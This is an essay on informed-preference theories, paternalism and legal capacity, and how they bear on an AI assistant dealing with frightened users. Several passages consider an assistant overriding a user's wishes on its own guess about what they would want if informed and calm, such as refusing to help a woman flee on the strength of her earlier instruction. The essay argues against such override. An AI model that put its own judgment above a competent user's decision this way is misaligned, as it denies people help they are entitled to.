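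In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which are those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment, when medicine A would cure him. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi had also required the person to be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This requirement brings calm into the definition, though it doesn't specify which state of mind is most conducive.

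Harsanyi would discount the request of the user with health anxiety more than Bernheim does. He calls some preferences *spurious*, and one of his examples is a neurotic person's wish to wash their hands for the twentieth time, which he attributes to an inner compulsion that goes against what the person truly wants. A tenth request for reassurance looks similar, so for Harsanyi it may not express a real preference.

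That would be a dangerous conclusion for an assistant to reach by itself, and Harsanyi offers a check on it. He says that whether a drug user would be better off without the drug depends on the user's own considered judgment. A willingness to seek medical help is good evidence that the user's judgment is against the drug, but if the user decides after careful thought to carry on, we should conclude that the user would not be better off without it. The same check would distinguish someone who keeps asking about a symptom and hates doing it from someone who has thought it over and finds the habit worth the time.

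Harsanyi also points out that people want to have what they value, not just to believe they have it. The user wants to be healthy as well as to feel reassured. An assistant that calls a worrying symptom harmless reassures the user but may harm their health.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted a test that psychologists could in principle carry out. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire or aversion rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire. He considered a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment.

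Brandt's procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", relies only on facts and logic and is not a clinical treatment. Nobody may use praise, blame, rewards or personal prestige to change the person's mind, or induce relaxation. Brandt's ideal chooser is therefore informed but not necessarily calm.

This causes trouble when a fear persists despite the facts. Suppose the traveller pictures the accident figures every day for a year, believes them completely and still shakes at the thought of boarding. His aversion has survived, so Brandt has to call it rational. Another traveller, who learned the same fear in the same way but less deeply, loses it after a week, so Brandt has to call his irrational. The two fears differ only in how long they lasted, which seems a poor measure of whether they made sense.

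Brandt could reply in two ways. He could say that the year of figures was a poor trial, because the relevant facts include what an uneventful flight is like. Someone who vividly imagines boarding, taking off and landing safely is doing something close to exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear until it frightens them less. By the mid-1980s, studies had found long-term improvement in about 75% of people who had this treatment for agoraphobia or obsessive-compulsive disorder. If fear of flying responds similarly, most such fears would fail Brandt's test. Or he could say that a fear nothing can shift is a fact about the person, like a bad knee, and that it is sensible to plan around it. That is good advice, but it does not make the fear rational in any ordinary sense.

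The opposite case is a stronger objection to Brandt. In imaginal exposure, according to Psychiatric Times, patients vividly imagine what they fear, sometimes a worst case such as catching a deadly illness, so that the thought becomes less unpleasant. The woman in hiding could do the same with the thought of her former partner at the door. Nothing happens when she pictures it, so after enough repetitions the thought may hardly trouble her, although he is as dangerous as before.

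Suppose being found would be 100 times as bad for her as the trouble of hiding, and she has a 5% chance of being found if she does not hide. Avoiding that risk is then worth five times the trouble. If repetition reduces her aversion to being found to a tenth of its strength, avoiding the same risk is worth only half the trouble, and by Brandt's test she should stop hiding.

Brandt could answer that a change counts only if it comes from the content of the facts and not from repeating them. He could add that repetition probably dulls her alarm more than her wish not to be hurt, and that this wish, together with the true facts, is enough to justify hiding. Both answers help, but the first is hard to apply. Cognitive psychotherapy is meant to work through repetition, and an observer couldn't easily tell how much her fear faded because she learned something and how much because she got used to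 the facts.

### Railton's adviser

Sidgwick, Harsanyi and Brandt all ask what the improved person would want. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) makes the improved person an adviser instead. Railton pairs an actual person, A, with an imagined A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. He asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, if A+ were about to find himself in A's actual condition.

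His example is Lonnie, a tourist who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear fluids. He has no use for the fluids himself, but he would still want Lonnie to want them.

The two questions have much the same answer for Lonnie and the milk, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. For frightened people, they often have different answers. If the traveller were informed and free of fear, he would choose for himself to board on Friday and would enjoy the view. But the actual traveller will be afraid during the flight. An adviser who knows this has to count the terror as something he will go through, so the best advice depends on what he is like.

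| If the adviser knows that the traveller... | The adviser would probably want him to... |
|---|---|
| calms down soon after take-off | take Friday's flight |
| stays terrified to the end and seldom needs to travel | take the train |
| would respond well to treatment and has many trips ahead | get treatment and book a later flight |
| can do the meeting equally well by video | stay at home |

The adviser might even accept the drive if there were no train and the dread were bad enough, but would not believe that driving is safer.

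Railton uses an example about knowledge to explain why we shouldn't ask what A+ wants for himself. A+ already knows everything, so he has no wish to learn more, but he might well want the ignorant A to learn. A fully informed adviser may also want someone to stop seeking information. The fully informed version of a user with health anxiety knows that the symptom is harmless and that another hour of reading about symptoms will produce new worries, so they may want the actual user to close the laptop. In that case, more information is bad for the user, even though what is good for them is defined partly by full information.

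Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self is also limited by what it could reliably convey to me, because it can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. If the traveller is convinced at midnight that Friday's plane will crash, and nothing will change his mind before then, it would be irrational for him to want to board. His informed self has to recommend something that makes sense given that belief, perhaps taking the train.

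Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, his tastes and the effect of milk on his stomach, determine what is good for him, and that the adviser's wishes do not. The adviser is a way of picturing how those facts bear on him. Railton adds a second tourist, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Tad does better because his wants fit his interests better. This is useful for an assistant, which can't simulate a perfect adviser but can collect some of the facts the adviser would use, such as how long the fear lasted on the last flight.

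### Authority and distance

Connie Rosati doubted in 1995 that the adviser's opinion should carry any weight. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, summarises her starting point as the claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Taking in every fact about every life open to the traveller might change the adviser's character so much that the traveller would find him a stranger. He might see fear of flying as childish, but a stranger's knowledge does not by itself give his wishes authority.

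One reply is that people often take advice from better-informed strangers. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that travellers ask local people with similar tastes where to eat, and that it would be odd for a traveller to reject their advice because the resulting wish for noodles was not his own. He may not want noodles now, but if he would love them, that fact already connects them with him.

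Rosati's second objection is that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to become. For example, someone terrified of flying may wish to be a person who flies. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the wish is itself one of the person's motives, so an informed self would take it into account. I think this reply is right, but it doesn't settle how much the wish should count against the fear.

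Rosati's objection is strongest when the adviser differs most from the person being advised. A traveller who has learned one accident rate is still recognisably himself, and the uninformed traveller would probably trust that version's judgment over his own. He has less reason to trust a version of himself who knows everything.

### Whether anyone could compare the options

Even a willing adviser may not be able to do the job. Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable, because nobody could know at first hand what all the lives open to a person would be like. In one of his examples, an adviser comparing all the first kisses she might have had would need to experience each of them as a first kiss, but after the first she can no longer do that. Wiping her memory between kisses doesn't obviously help, because at the end she has to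 remember them all at once, and she would remember them as someone who has had many.

Fear also depends on what a person has not experienced. Someone boarding a plane after ten years on the ground would feel different if they had flown the day before. An adviser who has lived through a thousand of the traveller's possible flights knows how they end, but may no longer be able to feel what the traveller feels at the gate.

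The objection is strongest against theories that rank whole lives. An assistant usually deals with smaller choices, such as between two ways of getting to a meeting, and the traveller may have tried both. Railton similarly argues that we often know quite well how learning one thing would change someone's desires, and that a long series of such changes might add up to full information. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter. For a frightened person, it may well matter. Someone who sees the crash footage before hearing the accident rate may end up with a different attitude from someone who hears the rate first.

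### Many vivid descriptions of the same facts

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988), objects to the instruction to present facts vividly. The same fact can appear as a number, a photograph or a story, and each can move a person differently, so Brandt's test has no single result until someone picks a presentation.

At the average rates given earlier, all of these statements about a thousand-mile trip are true:

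- The drive is nearly 180 times as likely to kill him as the flight.
- The drive adds about five chances in a million of dying.
- If he flew this distance every day, he could expect to survive for about 90,000 years before a fatal accident.
- If he drove it every day, he could expect to survive for about 500 years.

The first statement makes driving sound reckless, and the last makes it sound perfectly safe. An accurate photograph of wreckage would probably have more effect than any of them. Allan Gibbard made a similar point against Brandt in 1990. He argued that dwelling vividly on other people's digestion might put a man off eating in company without showing that he had been wrong to enjoy it.

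A defender of the test could count only those preferences that survive every fair presentation of the options. If the traveller would choose the train after hearing all four statements in any order, the objection does not apply to him. If his choice depends on which he heard last, he has no informed preference between the options, or at least none that an assistant could appeal to. This makes the test less likely to credit people with preferences they don't have, but it will give no answer for many of the people who most need help deciding. Someone must also decide which presentations are fair.

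### Choosing the conditions

Each account has to say what counts as an improvement, and critics suspect that philosophers choose the improvements that give the answers they already believe in. David Enoch developed this charge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We replace a watch's flat battery before reading it because a watch is supposed to track the correct time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is hard to see why their actual desires need correcting. If something else determines what is good for them, their desires are only evidence of it.

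Sobel replies with an analogy to ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between samples and makes sure that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first. The tester can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. These precautions let the person respond to the ice cream as it is, just as information lets people's desires respond to their options as they are. Someone who wants an option under a false description doesn't, in one sense, really want that option.

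This is a good argument for informing people, but calming them needs a separate argument. In Bernheim's terms, the traveller's fear after the crash coverage is part of the frame, like the toothpaste, while his fear on board is part of the outcome, like the flavour. Removing the fear caused by the coverage would improve the test, but making him so calm that he can't imagine being afraid on board would make his forecast worse.

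"Calm" should mean free of feelings that distort the forecast, and someone has to decide which feelings those are. Anyone who simply ranks calm people's preferences above frightened people's has taken a side before looking at the facts, and Enoch's charge applies fairly well to such an account.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI should work out idealised preferences. He was writing about a future machine far more capable than people, and what its designers should ask it to do.

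Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for A, but his *volition* is for B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate the volition of all humanity: what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. He meant this only as a starting procedure, which could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes were for something better.

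The essay also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong or become less trustworthy, and they apply to individuals too.

| Measure | Meaning | A frightened user |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable. | Nobody knows whether the traveller will calm down after take-off. |
| Muddle | The person's wishes conflict whatever happens. | The user with health anxiety is upset without an answer and doubts every answer. |
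| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the person as they are now. | The traveller would readily accept an accident rate, but might need months to see the point of treatment. |

When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's young AI leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. He also wanted it to need less certainty to act on a distant future self's "stop" than on its "do this". This caution is sensible for a machine with power over everyone, but inaction is also a risk for someone like the woman in hiding.

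Yudkowsky's list of conditions does not include calm. The clause that applies to fear is the one about the people we wish we were, which concerns people's desires about their own desires. This clause handles the three users better than a general preference for calm. The traveller may well wish he were not afraid of flying, and the user with health anxiety very probably wishes to stop checking. The woman wishes she were out of danger, but while the danger lasts she has no reason to wish she didn't notice it.

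Enoch's objection still partly applies to the clause. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers choose the starting point and that their choice could greatly affect the result. He answers that each step should begin from people's own judgments. Asking what people would count as wisdom if they were wiser is circular, but we can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more, and then repeat the question from there. This reduces the programmers' influence, though they have still chosen "knew more" as the first step.

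He also says the essay does not explain how to build any of this. A machine would need a detailed model of each mind, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it couldn't get one from behaviour alone.

### From a definition to a licence

Suppose one of these theories is right, and what is good for the traveller is whatever an informed adviser would want for him. It still wouldn't follow that an assistant with a good guess about the adviser's opinion may act on it, because a definition of someone's good doesn't establish who may pursue it, or how.

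In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred choose badly and learn from it. Fred's volition is the same in every case. Some of these responses respect him and others manipulate him, but the definition of his volition gives no way to tell which.

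The usual objection to acting on such guesses, that they may be wrong, is true but incomplete. In the earlier example with the slow train, flying was better for the traveller by $99 if his fear was a fault, and worse by $51 if it was a burden he had to bear. If nothing else mattered, an assistant should get him onto the plane whenever it thought the chance of a fault was above 34%, since 0.34 × $99 is about the same as 0.66 × $51. Most people would want much better grounds than that before letting a machine overrule them. The calculation already includes the risk of error, so that risk can't be their only reason.

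The calculation leaves out the traveller's standing to decide. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, distinguishes the view that taking a person into account morally means promoting something about her, such as her well-being, from the view that it means respecting something about her. A theory of idealised preference specifies what to promote, but it doesn't show that promoting is all we owe people. Heath (1988) warned that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would have disturbing implications for personal freedom.

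A supporter of the theory could answer that it already accounts for freedom. Many people, if fully informed, would still want to run their own lives and would accept some mistakes as a result, so a good adviser would often want the traveller to decide for himself. That is probably true of most people, but this answer makes the traveller's right to decide depend on the adviser's opinion, and someone whose adviser didn't care about independence would lose that right.

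Yudkowsky thought that a human friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky made an exception for a genie whose master insists on a fatal wish. He thought a genie that explained the danger and then obeyed would be no better than a murderer.

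Today's assistants are more like the friend. They have little information about the user, their guesses about what the user would want if informed and calm are unreliable, and cancelling a flight is not life-threatening. An assistant that refuses to help with something deadly can also give its own reasons, without claiming to know what the user really wants.

Guessing what a person would want is much easier to justify when the person can't be asked, as with the unconscious patient whose doctor had only an old survey. The traveller is awake and typing, and once he has the facts, his own answer is better evidence of his informed preference than any guess about what he would want.

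## When a frightened person's decision is still their own

The traveller's right to decide does not depend on whether he decides well. If a patient refuses an operation that would save her life, her doctor usually has to accept the refusal, even when certain of the diagnosis. But doctors may override some refusals, sometimes because of the patient's fear. Philosophers and courts have tried to work out when a choice made in fear is still the person's own.

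### Soft paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, the official may force him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if crossing is only risky, the man alone can judge whether it is worth it, so the official should warn him and let him go. Mill made an exception for children, the delirious and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection.

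Severe fear could be such a state, though Mill didn't specify how severe. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a fuller account in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended *soft paternalism*, which allows others to interfere with a choice that endangers only the chooser if the choice isn't voluntary enough, or until they can find out whether it is. He rejected *hard paternalism*, which also allows interference with fully voluntary choices for the chooser's own good. This distinction differs from Sunstein's between means and ends, because forcing a calm, well-informed man to take the safer route is hard paternalism even if it serves his own ends.

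Feinberg considered a choice perfectly voluntary only if the person is competent, knows the relevant facts, and is free from coercion, manipulation and temporary disturbances such as strong emotion, exhaustion, pain or severe time pressure. Hardly anyone meets this standard, so he asked only whether a choice is voluntary enough. He set a higher standard when the possible harm is larger, more likely or harder to undo.

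A traveller who believes that driving is safer is like the man at the bridge, since he doesn't want the extra risk he is about to take. But there is plenty of time to warn him. He may still be agitated once he knows the figures, but the drive adds only about five in a million to his risk of dying, so his decision has to meet only a low standard of voluntariness. The standard would be much higher for someone who panics about a bank collapse and tells an agent to send a lifetime's savings to a stranger's account. Feinberg's account would support delaying that payment to find out what is going on.

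If the standard for competence rises with the danger of a decision, a patient may count as competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, although both decisions require the same information. An outsider's opinion of the outcome then helps to decide whether the choice counts as the patient's own, which soft paternalism aims to prevent. A mistake does more harm when the stakes are high, so it seems better to ask for stronger evidence about the person's state without demanding greater ability.

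### Wanting the fear to win

On Feinberg's list, strong emotion counts against a choice no matter what the emotion is about. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that can distinguish one fear from another. *Personal Autonomy and Mental Capacity* (Freyenhagen, 2009) explains the accounts of autonomy that grew out of it. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about which of those to act on. An unwilling addict takes the drug despite not wanting to act on the craving. On these accounts, people act autonomously when they endorse the desire they act on, so the unwilling addict lacks autonomy.

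Suppose a woman is terrified of needles and cautious in the mountains, where she turns back at the first sign of a storm. Her heart pounds in both situations. She is ashamed of the phobia, and when it makes her cancel a vaccination, she wishes her desire for the injection had been stronger. But she is glad of her caution in the mountains and would worry if she lost it. By Frankfurt's test, turning back is her own decision, but cancelling the vaccination is not, or not fully.

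The user with health anxiety may be much like the unwilling addict, wanting one more answer and wishing not to want it. The traveller's case depends on whether he sees himself as phobic or prudent. The woman in hiding hates being afraid, but she wants to act on her desire to hide. An assistant that asked only whether she wants to be rid of her fear would misunderstand her, because the test concerns the desire she acts on, not the feeling behind it.

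Disowning a fear doesn't automatically give other people the right to overrule it. The woman with the needle phobia may want to deal with it in her own time, and she would be furious if a nurse held her down. People can also endorse a desire because of the condition that produced it. Someone who has stayed indoors for twenty years out of fear may be proud of being careful. Freyenhagen points out that on a purely Frankfurtian account, we couldn't discount that endorsement just because it came from an illness.

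### Preferences shaped by bad circumstances

Poverty, violence and lack of choice can also shape what people endorse. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference *adaptive* when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing or controlling the change. After avoiding planes for years, the traveller might insist that he never wanted to see Japan. Elster would not object if he had thought about the trip and deliberately given it up. But if the wish faded only to spare him frustration, his not wanting to go is poor evidence that he wouldn't have enjoyed it.

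The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges such preferences more by their content. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a violent husband and seems to have considered abuse bad but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that governments should secure certain basic capabilities, including safety from violence, for everyone, even people who have stopped asking for them. But she would generally leave adults free to decide whether to use these capabilities.

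Serene Khader accepts that deprivation can lead people to settle for things that are bad for them. But in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she warns against concluding that they can't think for themselves. Many have ordinary values but terrible options. A woman who stays with a violent husband may know exactly what he is doing to her and judge that leaving would cost her the children, her income or her life. Outsiders could help her by improving her options, but not by discounting her judgment. When they suspect an adaptive preference, Khader wants them to work out a response with the person who has it.

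Her warning applies to the woman in hiding. Suppose she asks an assistant to help her write a friendly message to her former partner, to keep him calm until Saturday, when she can move. If the assistant doesn't know her plan, it may think years of abuse have taught her to placate him. Or suppose she wants to leave her job and stop seeing friends because he waits outside her office and one of her friends tells him where she is. To an assistant that doesn't know this, her decision looks like anxious avoidance.

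If the assistant misreads her, it may suggest that she is imagining the worst and should sleep on it. She could lose a night she needed to get away. She may also begin to doubt her own judgment, although women's predictions improved forecasts of violence in the study by Weisz and colleagues. If her former partner used to tell her she was imagining things, she may close the conversation and not ask anyone else.

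The opposite mistake is often less harmful, because precautions such as turning off location sharing are only a small inconvenience if nobody is following the user. But the assistant could do serious harm if it also told someone who wrongly believes they have a stalker that the stalker was real.

### The legal test of capacity

A person can be frightened, mistaken or living in terrible circumstances and still have the legal right to decide. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people are unable to make a decision for themselves if they can't do one of the following:

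- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not deciding at all
- retain that information, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by any means

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Under section 2 of the Act, nobody can prove a lack of capacity merely by pointing to someone's condition, or to behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The law presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone who claims that a person lacks it has to show that this is probably true. An unwise decision alone does not justify treating someone as unable to decide.

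Bernheim would set aside a traveller's choice to drive rather than fly if he made it believing that one flight in a thousand crashes. In law the decision is still his if he is *able* to understand an explanation in simple language, and a man who believes a wrong figure only until someone corrects him clearly has that ability. If he considers the right figure and still drives, he has weighed it, because the law does not set a minimum weight that he must give it.

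### Miss MB and the needle

In *Re MB* (1997), the English Court of Appeal had already considered when fear takes away the ability to decide, and its ruling depended on the facts of the case.

Miss MB was about 23 and 40 weeks pregnant. Her baby was lying feet first, and doctors put the risk to the child at 50%, though there was little physical danger to her. She agreed to a caesarean and signed consent forms, but she was terrified of needles and refused blood tests and an injected anaesthetic. A consultant suggested giving the anaesthetic through a mask, which carries a higher risk that the patient will inhale the contents of her stomach. She eventually agreed. Two days later an anaesthetist explained the situation to her, including that risk, and she refused the operation.

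Then she went into labour. Her general practitioner talked to her that evening, and she agreed again. At nine o'clock she got onto the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away.

The hospital applied for a court order at 9.25 p.m. Half an hour later a judge declared that the doctors could operate, using reasonable force if necessary. Three judges heard Miss MB's appeal at 11 p.m. and dismissed it at about 1 a.m. Later that morning she signed another consent form and cooperated with the anaesthetic, and the surgeon delivered a healthy boy without anyone having to use force.

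The Court of Appeal judges said that a competent woman may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she or her child will die. Doctors may do no more than try to persuade her. The judges accepted that fear "may be a rational reason for refusal", but said it can also "paralyse the will" and so destroy the ability to decide. Panic and irrationality don't amount to incapacity in themselves, though they may be evidence of it.

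The judges decided that fear had paralysed Miss MB. The psychiatrist who examined her had no doubt that she wanted the caesarean and understood why she needed it. He found no psychiatric disorder apart from her phobia. But at the sight of the needle or mask, he said, she could not consider anything else, and so could not weigh the information and choose. The court concluded that she was temporarily incompetent and that the operation was in her best interests.

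The Court of Appeal was less comfortable with a case from the previous year, in which a woman in labour in Rochdale had said that she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought she was fully competent, but the judge, who had very little time and almost no information, decided that nobody who spoke like that in the pain of labour could weigh up anything properly. The appeal judges doubted that he had evidence for this. The woman later changed her mind and consented. She had been through the operation before and knew what she was refusing, whereas Miss MB wanted the operation but was stopped by her fear of the needle.

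Even in Miss MB's case, it is less clear than the ruling implies whether fear gave her a reason to refuse or paralysed her will. She had been refusing needles for eight weeks, not just at the moment of panic, and on the last afternoon she withdrew her consent after hearing about a real risk. Her barrister argued that the hospital had had plenty of time to investigate her capacity earlier. The best argument for the ruling is that she had repeatedly asked for the caesarean, so the doctors would have overridden one refusal to carry out a decision she had made herself.

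Very few people who type a request to an assistant are in the state Miss MB was in on the operating table. If the traveller can compare routes and ask about hotels, he is still using information, however frightened he is.

### Values that seem to come from an illness

Miss MB's panic passed, and her own wishes were clear before and after it. Anorexia nervosa is harder to judge, because the fear of gaining weight can last for years and become part of what a person values.

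In 2006 Jacinta Tan and colleagues published a small interview study of young women with anorexia. They also gave them the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that clinicians widely use to assess competence. Grisso and Appelbaum (2006), who developed the MacCAT-T, summarise the results in *Appreciating Anorexia*. The patients typically understood their illness and reasoned about treatment without difficulty. Yet some said they knew they might die and would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting. Tan and colleagues suggested that such *pathological values*, values that come from the illness, might reduce competence in a way the usual tests miss.

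Grisso and Appelbaum thought that American tests could already cover these cases through the criterion of *appreciation*, the ability to apply information to one's own situation. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, a separate commentary on the same study, argued that the MacCAT-T focuses too much on cognition and that its categories only appear to be value-free. Demian Whiting argued that pathological values do not remove capacity. Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009) replied to him in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept* that capacity depends on autonomy, which these values could plausibly undermine.

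Whiting's side has a serious worry that no patient with anorexia could ever pass a capacity test if her refusal to eat proves that her values are ill, and her ill values prove that she can't refuse. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) reports that an observer at a court hearing raised this possibility after listening to an eloquent patient called Pam. The observer was surprised at how hard the psychiatrists found it to show why Pam lacked capacity. Tan, Stewart and colleagues share the worry to some extent. In *Studying Penguins to Understand Birds*, they reject the idea that a diagnosis alone could justify overriding someone.

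Assessors judge that some patients with anorexia have the capacity to make their own decisions. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia. Clinicians judged that 46 of them had full capacity, and the MacCAT-T test put the number at 43. So the test does find problems in many patients, but the similar totals can't show whether both methods miss the same pathological values. Doctors also disagree about whether anorexia removes capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians who treat eating disorders and found that 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States believed that patients with anorexia lack capacity.

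English courts have tended to rely on the requirement to use or weigh information. *Problems of Control* describes a case in which the judge found that a woman lacked capacity because her obsessive fear of weight gain "overpowers all other thoughts". This is close to the reasoning in *Re MB*, except that this woman's fear was persistent.

Philosophical theories of autonomy don't settle the dispute either, as Freyenhagen shows by applying three of them to anorexia. Frankfurt's requires people to endorse the desires they act on, and patients who see the illness as part of who they are may pass. A second theory also requires that nothing undermined the process by which they came to endorse those desires, but many patients reason coherently and would pass that too. A third requires people to respond to objective reasons, such as the value of their own health. Most patients would fail, but clinicians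 would have to judge which values are good enough, which the law's protection of unwise decisions is meant to prevent.

Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose assessing whether patients can use their values, whatever those values are. Patients need to have values, access them when deciding, reason with them and act on the result. Fear of needles can block access, so that someone who wants treatment can't feel that wish when the syringe appears. Other patients feel a value but can't act on it. One patient with anorexia longed to eat a bowl of melon that her mother had brought, but her hands shook and she couldn't do it. Harcarik and colleagues count such a problem as incapacity only if it is substantial and results from some dysfunction of the mind or brain.

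This handles inner conflict well, but it doesn't help much with the patients whose cases started the dispute, because a woman who calmly and consistently prefers death to gaining weight seems able to use her values. It may also be hard to tell people who lack a value from people who have it but can't use it. Appelbaum has argued that anyone proposing a new criterion should have to show that it identifies the right people and that different assessors reach the same answer. Harcarik and colleagues accept that they don't yet have such data.

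Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 with current or recent anorexia. All of them thought it right to override a refusal to save a life, and many were grateful in hindsight for treatment they had resisted. But most thought compulsion was undesirable and unhelpful when life was not in danger. They also cared less about whether they had been free to choose than about their relationships with parents and staff. The study recruited through treatment centres, so it would have missed most people who stayed away from treatment, and it could not include those who had died.

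This is a reason for restraint in overriding the wishes of the user with health anxiety. Their wish for reassurance may well come from a disorder, but a tenth answer doesn't threaten their life, and people who have lived with a much more dangerous disorder mostly oppose compulsion when life isn't at risk.

### Instructions that bind a later self

People who expect illness to change their minds can try to decide on their treatment in advance. In a *self-binding directive*, psychiatric patients consent to future hospital admission or treatment that they expect to refuse in a crisis. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Patients can't revoke a directive in the circumstances they wrote it for, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains. Dutch law has provided for these directives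 since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

The best evidence on patients' views comes from a survey of people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom. Of 932 respondents, 77% thought it was a good idea for people to be able to have their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One said they wanted to die only when depressed, and feared that doctors would act on the wrong wish.

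Another 65 people rejected the idea, and 40% of them said their thinking when unwell could be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

The percentages probably overstate support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers. The question also began by saying that some people think such statements are a good idea, and it didn't mention forced treatment. But 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, so most had some experience of what they were discussing.

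The main objection to these directives is that the later self may have learned something. Ulysses is an easy case, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him and hearing it gave him no good reason to change course. A woman who asks in her birth plan for no anaesthetic and then begs for it in labour has learned what the pain is like. Most people would expect her midwife to listen. Some respondents in the bipolar survey similarly wrote that plans go out of date and that hypothetical situations are hard to foresee.

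Psychiatric directives offer a partial answer. Most respondents assumed that a directive would take effect only after the person had lost the capacity to decide about treatment, and only 12 worried about ensuring this. People who have had several episodes may also know from experience how their thinking changes. But frightened people often keep the capacity to decide, and their fear may be a response to news.

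Suppose the woman in hiding has a false alarm in March and, embarrassed, tells her assistant not to help if she panics and wants to leave home again. In June she sees her former partner's car outside her child's school. If the assistant then refused to help her leave, it would be holding her to a decision she made before she knew about the car.

The traveller's instruction never to cancel a flight after ten at night is more reasonable, because he is unlikely to learn anything about the risk from one more evening of crash coverage. But he can still understand and weigh information after ten, so by medical standards the instruction isn't enough to justify overriding him. It would be a good reason to remind him of what he said and ask what has changed.

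### What a clinician can check

The hospital had many ways to find out whether Miss MB's refusal was her own. Its notes recorded what she had accepted and refused. The psychiatrist met her with her partner present and saw her listen with interest, and without distress, while the midwife described the surgeon's cut, so he could tell that she was afraid of the needle and not of the operation. The staff also had a strong legal reason to be careful, since treating a competent patient without her consent is generally an assault. When they asked a court for permission, her own barrister argued against them, and three more judges reviewed the result within hours.

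An assistant has far less to go on, and a user's messages can be misleading about their state of mind. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, found that anxiety could drive the decisions of people with anorexia while they gave other reasons for them. A calm message about the price of flights may therefore come from someone who is terrified, and a frantic one from a woman who is thinking clearly about how to get away. An assistant can't have a psychiatrist examine either of them. Asking relatives is often impossible and sometimes dangerous, because the person who knows the woman best may be the man she is hiding from. And if an assistant wrongly decides that a user is in no state to choose, no judge will hear an appeal that night or the next.

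When Miss MB was no longer responding to the midwife or the consultant, her general practitioner went to talk to her, which needs much less authority than deciding for her. He came back with her conditions. She would have the operation if she didn't see or feel the needle and had no drip, and no catheter afterwards. The agreement failed when she saw the mask, but it had brought her to the operating table without anyone overruling her.

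## How an assistant can honour, question or override a preference

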